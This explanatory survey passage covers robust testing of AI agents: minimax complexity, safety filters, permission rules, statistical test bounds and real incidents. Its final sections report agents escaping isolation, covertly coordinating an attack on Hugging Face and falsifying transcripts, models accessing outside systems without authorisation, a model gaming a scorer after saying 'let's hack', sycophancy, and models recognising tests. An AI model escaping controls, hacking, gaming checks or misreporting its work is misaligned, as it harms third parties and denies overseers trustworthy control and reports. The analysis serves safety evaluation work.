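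They also prove that if some dependence on history of size η (eta) remains, it raises the bound by at most Tη/2. For a task of ten calls (T = 10), η must be at most 0.01 to keep that increase within 5 percentage points. Random variation alone could produce an apparent η of up to about 0.20 in the file-system data, so the test was much too coarse to confirm that the assumption held closely enough.

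### Recovering instead of refusing

The third assumption, that halting is always safe, fails for an agent steering a car. If the agent refuses to act as the car approaches an obstacle at speed, the refusal can cause a crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that a filter for language-model agents needs a fallback that can choose a better action.

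The filter from the previous section, with its monitor, fallback and intervention rule, has been adapted to agents that receive their observations as text. The designer defines failure by its consequences, such as a collision or a bank balance below the user's monthly living costs. Reinforcement learning then trains the monitor to predict how close the agent will come to failure, and the fallback to keep the agent as far from failure as possible.

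Suppose a shopping agent manages an account with $1,000 that must never fall below $600, and a $300 bill is due tomorrow. The agent proposes a $150 purchase. A filter that only checks for harmful text would allow it, and the balance would still be $850 after the purchase. Paying the bill tomorrow would then reduce it to $550, below the limit. A monitor that predicts consequences would reject the purchase, and the fallback could suggest one that costs $100 or less.

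The equation that Pandya and colleagues use averages over what might happen next, whereas the robot filters were designed for the worst disturbance, so this isn't a full minimax calculation. If a purchase were equally likely to leave the user $300 above the limit or $100 below it, the average margin would be $100 and the purchase could pass, but a worst-case filter would reject it. Pandya and colleagues note that a cautious version, which requires safety in every state consistent with the agent's information, would be a minimax problem again.

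They tested the filters in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. They report that the monitors detected unsafe behaviour more accurately than existing guardrails did, and that adding recovery actions balanced safety and task performance better than refusal alone. A single filter could also work with several language models without access to their parameters.

These measurements do not bound the chance of failure. Reinforcement learning only approximates the monitor and the fallback, and both depend on the text they receive, so false tool results like those in Zhan and colleagues' experiments could mislead the filter as well as the agent. The training also needs an environment in which the agent can fail repeatedly, while Baheri and Wei's method can use logs from an agent that has never failed.

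### Permission rules that can only tighten

Some restrictions don't depend on predictions. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit rules to define which actions a company's agent may take. "Policy" here means a set of permissions and duties, not the agent's way of choosing actions. An action is allowed only if it passes every check, including checks on the user's identity, the tool, the type of data, the remaining budget and any required human approval. The actions that pass form the *admissible set*, and the agent may choose freely among them.

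The algebra governs what happens when bundles meet, for example when one agent passes part of a task to another. A hypothetical case looks like this:

| | Agent that delegates | Agent that receives the task | Permissions for the delegated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search, write | Search, write, email | Search, write |
| Budget | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Human approval before writing | No | Yes | Yes |

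Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combined permissions never allow more than either original bundle does, and never restrict more than the two bundles together require. The proofs are short, because a tool missing from one list can't appear in the overlap of both. The result matters because an agent could otherwise escape a restriction by handing the forbidden step to a less restricted agent.

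Budgets need an extra rule. If an agent with $10 left calls three helpers at once, and each may spend up to $10, together they could spend $30. The paper therefore requires the amounts set aside for the agent and its helpers to total no more than the remaining budget.

The researchers compared their system with a simpler one that checked only the user's role and a list of permitted tools. Their test contained 1,936 actions, of which 842 broke a rule.

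| Measure | Roles and tool lists | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking actions stopped or held | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Permitted actions interrupted | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The 94.8% represents 798 actions, but the system refused only 619 of them outright. It sent 121 to a person to approve or reject, and in the other 58 cases it told the agent to save some usable work before its budget ran out. Tripathi and colleagues wrote both the rules and the test, so the figures measure how consistently the system applied its own rules, not how well it would withstand an outside attacker.

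The system let 44 rule-breaking actions through. It did worst on attempts to escape a restricted computing environment or network, stopping 34 of 43. Tripathi and colleagues attribute the misses to errors in the rules' input, such as mislabelled documents, missing risk tags and incompletely classified commands. Their proofs assume that this input is correct, so the misses don't contradict the proofs. To reduce the misses, a company would have to label its tools and data more accurately.

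## The cost of computing a worst case

Checking a tool call against a list of permissions takes milliseconds because it involves no search. Most other methods search for a worst case, and the computation they need depends on how many choices the adversary has and on the shape of the loss.

### A search inside every training step

Each step of ordinary training runs the policy, computes how the loss changes with the policy's parameters, and adjusts them slightly. Adversarial training first searches for conditions in which the policy does badly. If that search takes K steps, each about as long as an ordinary training step, training takes roughly K + 1 times as long. With K = 10, a three-day training run would take about 33 days.

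Designers can reduce the computation by using fewer search steps, but the policy then trains against a weaker adversary. They can also keep the adversary from the previous training step and improve it once per step, which only doubles the computation. An adversary trained this way may lag behind the policy, so its attack may no longer be the worst one.

A third option is to make the search easier by strengthening the penalty that Cheng and colleagues place on the adversary's moves. Suppose the recorded gust is x, the adversary changes it to v, and the loss is v². The adversary maximises

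$$v^2-\frac{(v-x)^2}{2\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.25, this expression has one peak, at v = 2x, which a program can find by climbing directly to it. The peak disappears at γ = 0.5, and at γ = 1 the loss grows faster than the penalty. With the stronger penalty at small γ, the search takes little computation, but the test covers only fairly mild shifts.

Finding the worst case takes further computation when the adversary chooses a whole probability distribution. A standard method solves a large linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. If each of n recorded scenarios can be moved to any of n places, the program has n² variables. That is a million for 1,000 scenarios and 10 billion for 100,000. Cheng and colleagues consider such methods practical only for small data sets, which is one reason they train a network to generate the scenarios.

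### How many steps a solution takes

The easiest minimax problems are *convex-concave*, meaning that the loss is bowl-shaped in the policy for any fixed adversary and dome-shaped in the adversary's choice for any fixed policy. With the other player's choice fixed, a choice that is best among nearby alternatives is therefore also best overall.

Even here, simple updates can circle outwards, as they did in the ridge-and-valley game. The *extragradient method* fixes this. Each player takes a trial step, measures the slope there, then returns and uses that slope for the real step. With the same step size, the distance from the solution shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.06 in 100 steps instead of growing to 0.16, but each player has to measure the slope twice per step. For convex-concave problems in general, the method reaches an error of ε in about 1/ε steps, which Cheng and colleagues report matches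 the known lower limit for methods of this kind.

The loss of a neural-network policy is not a bowl-shaped function of the policy's parameters, so researchers settle for a *stationary point*, where no small change to the policy reduces its worst-case loss by much. The number of steps needed to find one depends on how the loss varies with the adversary's choices.

| Policy's side | Adversary's side | Steps grow as | If ε falls tenfold |
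|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl-shaped | Dome-shaped | 1/ε | 10 times as many |
| Any smooth shape | Dome with a sharp peak | 1/ε² | 100 times |
| Any smooth shape | Dome with a sharp peak, noisy slopes | 1/ε⁴ | 10,000 times |
| Any smooth shape | Dome that may have a flat top | 1/ε³ | 1,000 times |
| Any smooth shape | Dome that may have a flat top, noisy slopes | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 times |

In the first row, ε measures the error in the solution, while in the others it measures how steep the remaining slope is. The rows therefore show how the required computation grows, but not which problem needs less of it at a given ε.

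A dome with a sharp peak is *strongly concave*. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) proves the 1/ε² rate for a method in which the adversary takes much larger steps than the policy. The bound also grows with κ², where κ (kappa) is the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to the dome's smallest curvature. *Complexity Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Optimization* (2021) proves that no method in a broad class can do better than √κ/ε², a limit that more elaborate methods nearly reach. When κ is 100, κ² is 10,000 and √κ is 10, so a better method can reduce computing time more than a faster computer would.

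If the top of the dome is flat, many conditions may tie as the worst case, and a small change to the policy can make the worst case jump from one side of the dome to the other. The basic problem of distributionally robust optimisation is in this class, because the expected loss is linear in the probabilities the adversary chooses. Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) prove in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that no method in a broad class can improve on the rates in the last two rows. Existing methods match those rates, apart from a logarithmic factor in the noiseless case. The noisy case is the usual one for agents, because engineers estimate slopes from a limited number of simulated runs.

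When the adversary's objective is dome-shaped, its reply to the final policy is close to the worst case for that policy, though a very different policy might do better. If the objective has several peaks, the search may stop at a lower one, so the reply is no longer assured to be close to the worst case.

### When neither side has a convenient shape

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a small example of a minimax problem with no stable pair of choices. The designer picks x and the adversary picks y, both between 0 and 1. The designer tries to minimize the loss, (x − y)², and the adversary tries to maximize it. If x is 0.3, the adversary moves to 1. The designer would then move to 1 as well, and the adversary would jump to 0. At least one player can always do better by moving, so methods that look for a point where both players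 stop cannot find one. A designer who must commit first can still limit the loss to 0.25 by picking 0.5.

Deciding whether such a point exists is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for doing so would also solve thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the problem is still hard even if each player is allowed to be in a position where it could improve its result by up to a fixed amount.

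Daskalakis and colleagues therefore study local solutions, in which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Suppose ε is 0.01 and neither the loss nor its slope can change faster than one unit per unit of distance. When δ is below 0.01, every point is a solution because the loss can't change by more than ε. For δ from 0.01 to about 0.14, a solution always exists but may be hard to find. When δ is comparable to the whole range of choices, a solution may not exist. Without an adversary, simple downhill steps would find a local solution in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the problem with an adversary is *PPAD-complete*.

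PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, although finding it may take far too long. The standard example, End-of-the-Line, is like searching a building with 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, each with at most one door in and one door out. The searcher starts in a room that has only a door out. The line of rooms that begins there must end somewhere, because the building is finite and looping back would require some room to have an extra door in. A short program can compute which rooms come before and after any given room, but nobody knows a reliable shortcut to the end. Following the line at a billion rooms per second could take 40 trillion years.

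A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. A fast method for local minimax problems would therefore also quickly solve End-of-the-Line and find equilibria in ordinary two-player games, which is another PPAD-complete problem. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, but the evidence against it is that researchers have looked for one since the 1990s without success.

The 2020 proof relied on joint limits on the two players, such as a rule that a drone's speed and the wind speed must add up to less than 20 m/s, so that a faster drone would face weaker wind. In most stress tests, the limits on the adversary don't depend on the policy, so the proof doesn't cover them. Joint limits can make even simple problems hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves PPAD-hardness under joint limits for problems whose losses are linear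 in each player's choice, which are easy to solve when the limits are separate.

Four results published in 2026 closed most of the gap:

- In February, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the local problem is PPAD-hard with separate limits. Their proof builds a loss whose local solutions encode the output of a logic circuit. If a part of the circuit fails, the failure reveals the answer to a second PPAD-hard problem, so either way a local solution answers a hard question.
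- In May, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, showed that a program that can only measure the loss and its slope at chosen points may need a number of measurements that grows exponentially with the number of variables. This holds whether or not PPAD problems turn out to be easy, and even if the program can think for as long as it likes between measurements.
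- In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for losses made only of terms such as xy, with each variable in at most three terms. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from exotic loss functions.
- In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, studied problems with one variable per player. They proved hardness for CLS, a smaller class than PPAD, in which a score rises with every step along the line. They also proved that any method without random choices needs a number of measurements that grows at least as fast as 1/√ε.

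The October result means that each further decimal place of accuracy requires at least 3.2 times as many measurements, but an engineer with two variables can still use a fine grid. The results for many variables are more serious in practice, because a wind pattern or a neural network has many.

These theorems all concern the hardest problems in a class, so a simple search may still work well on a particular drone's loss function, and engineers do train useful policies this way. But they can't cite a general theorem to show that their search came close to the worst case, and faster computers won't change that. Bernasconi and Castiglioni also explain why training so often cycles. In plain minimisation, the loss falls at every step and so measures progress, but their result indicates that the minimax problem has no such quantity.

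### Agents with a finite list of states

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty if the agent has a manageable number of states and actions and the uncertainty set is rectangular. They can then use the robust Bellman equation to solve the problem state by state. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that the problem is NP-hard in general if the set is not rectangular.

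Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, analyzes the cases in between for sets defined by linear inequalities. If the adversary chooses separately for every state and action, a computer can find a given policy's worst case in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the discount factor is also fixed, *policy iteration*, which alternately evaluates and improves a policy, finds the best policy in polynomial time too.

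If the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other, the best policy may have to randomise. Pérez proves only that the required memory is polynomial, so the running time might still be exponential.

The condition on the discount factor matters for agents that plan far ahead. Applying the Bellman equation repeatedly removes 99% of the initial error in fewer than 50 passes at a discount factor of 0.9, but it can take 459 passes at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999. Pérez shows that a polynomial-time method for every discount factor would also solve parity games, a class of infinite two-player games whose difficulty has been an open question for decades.

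Other work from 2026 separates uncertainty sets that allow fast computation from those that make it hard. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, studied sets that limit the change in each single probability. They proved that, for a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic operations policy iteration needs depends on the size of the model but not on how many digits its probabilities have. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, extended this result to sets that limit the total change in probability, and found hardness results for several other ways of measuring change. He also showed that policy iteration needs few rounds for any closed and bounded set if something else supplies each policy's worst case, so the difficulty lies in computing that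 worst case.

In October, *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) added Wasserstein sets to the sets whose worst case takes little compute to find. It also showed how to write the whole robust problem as one linear program, which designers can solve with standard software.

Using minimax regret instead of loss removes some of this advantage. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising regret is NP-hard even with a rectangular set. The comparison with the best possible policy links all the states together. A designer who uses regret to discount impossible tests may therefore have to accept an approximate answer.

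### Grids for the safety game

The exact safety game from the section on run-time filters also requires a finite list of states, which engineers create by laying a grid over the agent's possible states. With 100 points per dimension, the grid has a million points in three dimensions and a trillion in six. Researchers call this growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

The table assumes that each cell stores a four-byte number, that every pass checks 100 pairs of actions and disturbances per cell, and that the computer makes a billion checks per second.

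| Dimensions | Cells | Memory | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 4 megabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 megabytes | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes | 28 hours |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes | 3 billion years |

Six dimensions are enough for a drone's position and speed along three axes. Adding its tilt and rotation brings the total to twelve.

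Graphics processors can update many cells at once without significant loss of accuracy. However, at 100 points per dimension, a machine a million times faster can handle only three more dimensions in the same time. Using 20 points per dimension cuts a six-dimensional grid to 64 million cells, but the coarser grid could miss a narrow unsafe region between its points unless the designer adds a margin for the error.

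*Decomposition* splits the state into parts that hardly affect one another. If the drone's three axes were independent, three grids of 10,000 cells would replace the single grid of a trillion. Designers can treat any remaining influence between the axes as an extra disturbance, which keeps the guarantee but shrinks the safe set. A control shared by several axes is more dangerous. The drone might have enough thrust to resist a sideways gust or a downward one, but not both together. Analyzing each axis separately, with full thrust available to each, would wrongly classify the state as safe.

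*Neural approximation* removes the grid but loses the proof. Wu and colleagues trained the filter for their competing robot dogs on a workstation with one RTX 5080 graphics card, running 2,048 simulations in parallel. Their training method converges to a local solution of the safety game, and they leave formal guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem.

### Filters with a deadline

Wu and colleagues ran their filter on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots, with 20 milliseconds for each action. To meet this deadline, the filter makes a fixed number of attempts to improve an unsafe action and switches to the fallback if none succeeds. The deadline can reduce performance, because a longer search might have found a safe action closer to the one the policy proposed.

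A filter that computes every reachable place needs more computation. Hafez and colleagues used one to check a language model's plans for a wheeled robot and measured its running time in simulation on a laptop-class processor.

| Steps the filter looks ahead | 3 obstacles | 5 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s |
| 5 | 0.10 s | 0.16 s |
| 10 | 0.16 s | 0.22 s |

At its top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot travels 11 cm during the slowest check and 4 cm during a three-step check with five obstacles. This difference matters because the filter let the robot pass within 10 cm of obstacles. A filter that looked only one step ahead needed less computation, but it had to keep the robot 50 cm away and still allowed some collisions.

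The language model was slower than the filter. Hafez and colleagues used GPT-4o, whose usage limits at the time allowed at most 1.5 plans a second, or one every 33 cm of travel at top speed. A faster model would make the filter's own delay more noticeable.

### Proving a bound for a neural network

Proofs for filters and policies no longer hold when these are learned, because nobody has checked the network on every possible input. *Exact verification* checks every input in a limited set. Given a range for each input variable, it either proves that the output stays within a required limit or produces an input that breaks the limit.

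Many networks consist of *ReLU units*, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For example, a network might take an input x between −1 and 1 and add the outputs of two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The task is to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so a quick calculation that treats them separately gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. An exact method splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is zero or positive, the second unit outputs zero, and if x is negative, the first does, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases and the claim is proved.

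Each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. Their program still verified properties of 300-unit networks built for a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, because it ruled out most combinations without examining them.

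Current tools calculate quick bounds on graphics processors and split only the units that those bounds leave undecided. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2024. A tool that stops early can return "unknown", and the proofs it does complete are still valid.

A proof about one network output is also only part of a proof about an agent. A drone that makes 50 decisions a second uses its network 500 times in ten seconds, and each decision changes the next input. The tool has to track the range of possible states through all 500 steps, and small overestimates can build up until the estimated range covers the entire corridor.

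### What attack and defence cost

When designers cannot prove what the worst case is, they have to search for it, which takes computing time. In the ship experiments of Sitorus and colleagues, the most successful learning algorithm needed nearly two hours of training for each traffic situation in which it caused a collision, and the least successful needed about 3.3 hours.

Against real attackers, the amount of computing power designers use matters less than how it compares with the amount attackers use. In Go, an adversary found a new winning attack with only 8% of the computing power used for KataGo's first defence.

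Nikolaus Howe and colleagues measured the same balance between attack and defense compute for language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). Using more compute for an attack steadily raised its success rate, even against models with adversarial training. For every model they studied, attackers could keep pace with additional adversarial training by increasing their compute by a smaller factor than the defender did. Larger models started from a better position, however, and the researchers suggest, extrapolating beyond the models they tested, that defenders who keep increasing model size might gain the advantage in the long run.

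Defenders can also use more computing power when the model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI let reasoning models compute for longer before answering. The models had no adversarial training for the tasks, but the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as computation increased, although some attacks kept working. Operators who rely on this defence have to run the extra computation on every request, because they can't tell in advance which ones contain an attack.

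## What a passed test does and does not show

Designers often lack the resources to find the true worst case. When an agent passes the tests they could run, the conclusions they can draw depend on how they tested it.

| What the tester did | What a pass supports | What the conclusion relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a failure and found none | This search did not break the agent | How much of the uncertainty set the search covered |
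| Ran random trials and saw no failures | An upper limit on the failure rate | Independent trials that resemble the agent's real work |
| Proved a property of a model | No failure anywhere within the assumed limits | A correct model, specification and implementation |

### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose a drone fails on a share p of its flights, and a tester simulates n flights under conditions drawn independently from the nominal model. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, that chance is about 5%, and it is lower if the drone fails more often. If all 3,000 flights succeed, the tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The *rule of three* generalizes this result, putting the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n flights without a failure.

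Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, use the exact version to certify that a robot is almost always safe when it starts from a given set of states:

$$N \geq \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

N is the number of runs without a failure, ε is the highest failure rate the tester will accept, and 1 − β is the confidence. At 95% confidence, an ε of 1% requires 299 clean runs, 0.1% requires 2,995, and one in a million requires about 3 million. A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

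A limit of 0.1% on the failure rate may still be too high. A fleet that makes 10,000 flights a day could have ten failures a day and still be consistent with the test result.

The trials also have to be independent. If the tester takes the weather for all 3,000 flights from 30 recorded days, and the weather determines whether a flight fails, the test amounts to about 30 trials and the limit on the failure rate is nearly 10%. Repeated attempts also weaken the result. If a company tests 20 versions of a drone, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them completes 3,000 flights without a failure. Reporting only that version's result would be misleading.

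Even a properly run test applies only to the conditions the tester sampled from. For example, three thousand flights without a failure in ordinary weather do not put an upper limit on the failure rate in a storm.

### When a search finds nothing

The rule of three works because each random flight's chance of failing equals the failure rate. A search program picks each new run based on earlier ones, so all 3,000 runs may test the same small part of the uncertainty set. If none of them fails, the tester can't use 3,000 as the sample size in the formula.

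A search that finds no failure can support a firm conclusion if the tester knows what it covered. Suppose wind speed is the only uncertain quantity, and it ranges from 0 to 12 m/s. The tester tries every whole number, and the drone's smallest margin is 0.4 m. Suppose also that the physics limits the change in margin to 0.5 m for each 1 m/s change in wind. Every untested speed is within 0.5 m/s of a tested one, so its margin can be at most 0.25 m lower. That leaves at least 0.15 m, so the drone is safe at every wind speed in the range. But with a dozen uncertain quantities, a full grid would need too many tests to run.

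Without such knowledge, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on how bad the true worst case could be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models, citing a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in production. The Go programs that seemed robust until someone trained a better attacker had the same problem.

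Weng and colleagues prove a more general limit. If every possible system a tester might face is equally likely, then on average no order of trying the same scenarios reaches a given result faster than any other. This average includes an imaginary robot that fails only at low speed for every robot that fails at high speed. Searches work in practice because real machines have regularities, such as a smaller margin in a stronger wind. A tester who relies on a search should therefore explain why those regularities apply to the agent under test.

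Testers can measure a search's strength by planting known faults in copies of the agent. If the search finds 45 of 50, they have evidence that it finds faults of that kind. If it finds only five, then finding no faults in the real agent is weak evidence that it has none. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so this check is better at identifying a weak search than at confirming a strong one.

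### Conditions outside the tested set

A proof or a perfect search covers only the conditions that the designers included. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes a driverless car that might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane on a faster road. Whatever Waymo's tests covered, designers can easily miss a combination like this. They may include flooded streets at low speed and dry roads at high speed, but not flooded roads at high speed.

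Other agents can also create new conditions. Casper and colleagues note that a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among people might be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. The car could pass every test in today's traffic and then become less safe as more companies deploy self-driving cars.

Conditions left out of testing can matter even when they are rare. Suppose tests support a failure rate below 0.1% in the conditions they covered, and 0.5% of real flights take place in other conditions. If nothing is known about those flights, the designer has to allow for failure on all of them, and the upper limit on the overall failure rate rises to about 0.6%. Most of that comes from the untested conditions, so running more of the same tests could not bring it below 0.5%.

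Designers can make the agent detect when it has left the tested conditions and switch to its fallback. This replaces an unknown risk with a delay or a cancelled flight, if the agent can recognise the change and the fallback still works. A drone can measure wind above the tested limit, but it may have no sensor for a hazard its designers never thought of.

### A simulator unlike the world

In October 2016 the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars. After its parachute opened, the lander rotated faster than its motion sensor could measure. The software used the resulting false reading to calculate an altitude below ground, so it released the parachute too early and fired the braking thrusters for only about three seconds. The agency's inquiry, published in 2017, found that the engineers' models of the parachute had predicted much gentler motion.

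Engineers later reproduced the faulty landing sequence in a simulation by giving the software the false reading. But a search limited to the motion predicted by the parachute models would probably not have found the failure.

If the simulator and the world never differ by more than d in the probability they give to any event, then

$$\text{real failure rate} \leq \text{simulated failure rate} + d$$

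Suppose 3,000 simulated flights without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1% in simulation, but the real rate could be up to 2 percentage points higher. The upper limit on the real failure rate is then 2.1%. Another million simulated flights without a failure would lower that limit only to about 2%, so the tester would learn more by improving the simulator.

d is hard to measure over a whole flight because small errors build up. Prithvi Akella, Wyatt Ubellacker and Aaron Ames propose a more practical comparison in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022). They give the simulator and the real machine the same commands and use random trials to estimate how far their movements can differ. The designer then adds that difference to the simulation as another disturbance and checks the controller against it. This covers errors that appear in the paired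 trials, but the real machine can't safely try the most dangerous manoeuvres, where the simulator may be least accurate.

Engineers also need to check a failure found in simulation. If they can reproduce it on the real machine, it is a fault even if the simulator is inaccurate. They have no equally simple way to check a simulated pass.

### Harms that no rule mentions

A search for broken rules can't find a harm that the rules don't cover. In April 2025, according to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect that its model GPT-4o agreed with users too readily. The model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. More computing power would have helped only if the tests had treated excessive agreement as a failure.

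An agent can also meet a written specification without doing what the people who wrote it wanted. Casper and colleagues describe an AI system that stated "let's hack" and then exploited weaknesses in how a program scored its work. Its solutions passed the tests without solving the intended problems. The pressure to find such gaps increases when more depends on the score.

People who didn't write the specification can look for missing rules, and designers can add a rule after each incident or near miss. Designers can also give people who use the agent or live near it a way to report harm that the monitors don't measure. These steps reduce the number of missing rules, but nobody can tell from the specification alone whether any are still missing.

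### A hard rule and a software update

Waymo's school-bus recall involved a rule that was already clear. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and remain stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December 2025, states that some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

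According to the same filing, Waymo designed its software to avoid delaying priority vehicles, including school buses. That aim could conflict with the duty to remain stopped. In Dai and colleagues' terms, the duty is a structural constraint and avoiding delays is only a preference, so the software should never violate the duty to satisfy the preference. A stress test could have exposed such a conflict only if its scenarios kept the bus stationary long enough for the car to start moving again.

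The recall covered Waymo software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* on the consumer site CarComplaints. If the August release introduced the fault, earlier versions could have passed a perfect test of the school bus rule.

The update of 5 November may not have solved the problem either. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district counted 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses. Five came after Waymo sent a letter dated 5 November reassuring the district about its software updates. The NTSB then began investigating an incident of 12 January 2026 along with similar ones in Austin. These counts show that the cars could break a strict legal rule, but they don't give a failure rate, because that would require the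 number of stopped buses the cars met.

Testing every update from scratch is safest but slow, and replaying recorded tests can save some of the work. Suppose a new version makes exactly the same decisions as the old one in 2,960 of 3,000 recorded runs. If the simulator is otherwise unchanged, those results still hold, and the tester needs to rerun only the other 40. This works only if the developers haven't tuned the new version to the recorded runs. They also have to retrain any adversary that learned to exploit the old version, as the ship experiments showed.

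### Agents that left the test

In July 2026, an incident that OpenAI calls a "warning shot" occurred while the company was measuring the hacking abilities of several models that had fewer safeguards than its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got past the controls that should have isolated them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

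Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than 1,000 full transcripts. They warn that their data lacked a small part of the activity and that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

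The incident undermined the test as evidence in two ways. First, the agents shared discoveries, so their runs were not independent trials and a tester could not have applied the rule of three to the results. Second, the records were not fully trustworthy. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, although all the falsification they saw was small in scale.

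Impossible tasks added to the problem by affecting what the agents did. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes. A test designer who includes such tasks should give the agent an acceptable way to stop.

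Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs. OpenAI says that an internal team noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but that its significance was not clear to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July.

The incident led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that models in six of those runs had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a sealed simulation. Anthropic describes the cause as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment.

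Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked 3,000 runs chosen at random, it would have had about an 88% chance of finding none of the six. Finding none could have supported a claim that the rate was below 0.1%, yet real harm occurred at a rate more than 20 times lower than that.

Both companies ran these tests with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do, so their figures don't measure how often their public products would do the same. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. Both companies have since tightened their test environments, which Anthropic argues increasingly need the same standard of security as any other system in which its models run. A team that searches for an agent's worst behaviour should assume that the search might succeed, and check the test environment's boundary before starting.

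### Models that recognise a test

Some language models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation of a Claude 4.6 model by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. The model often said that it was probably in a test, so Apollo concluded that the results could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

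A statistical bound can be worthless if the model recognises a high proportion of the tests, though a small proportion isn't a problem. Suppose a model causes harm in 5% of the situations it believes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will take only about 30 in a set of 3,000 for real. It has about a 21% chance of causing no harm in any of those 30. The tester would then report a failure rate below 0.1%, when the rate in deployment was 5%.

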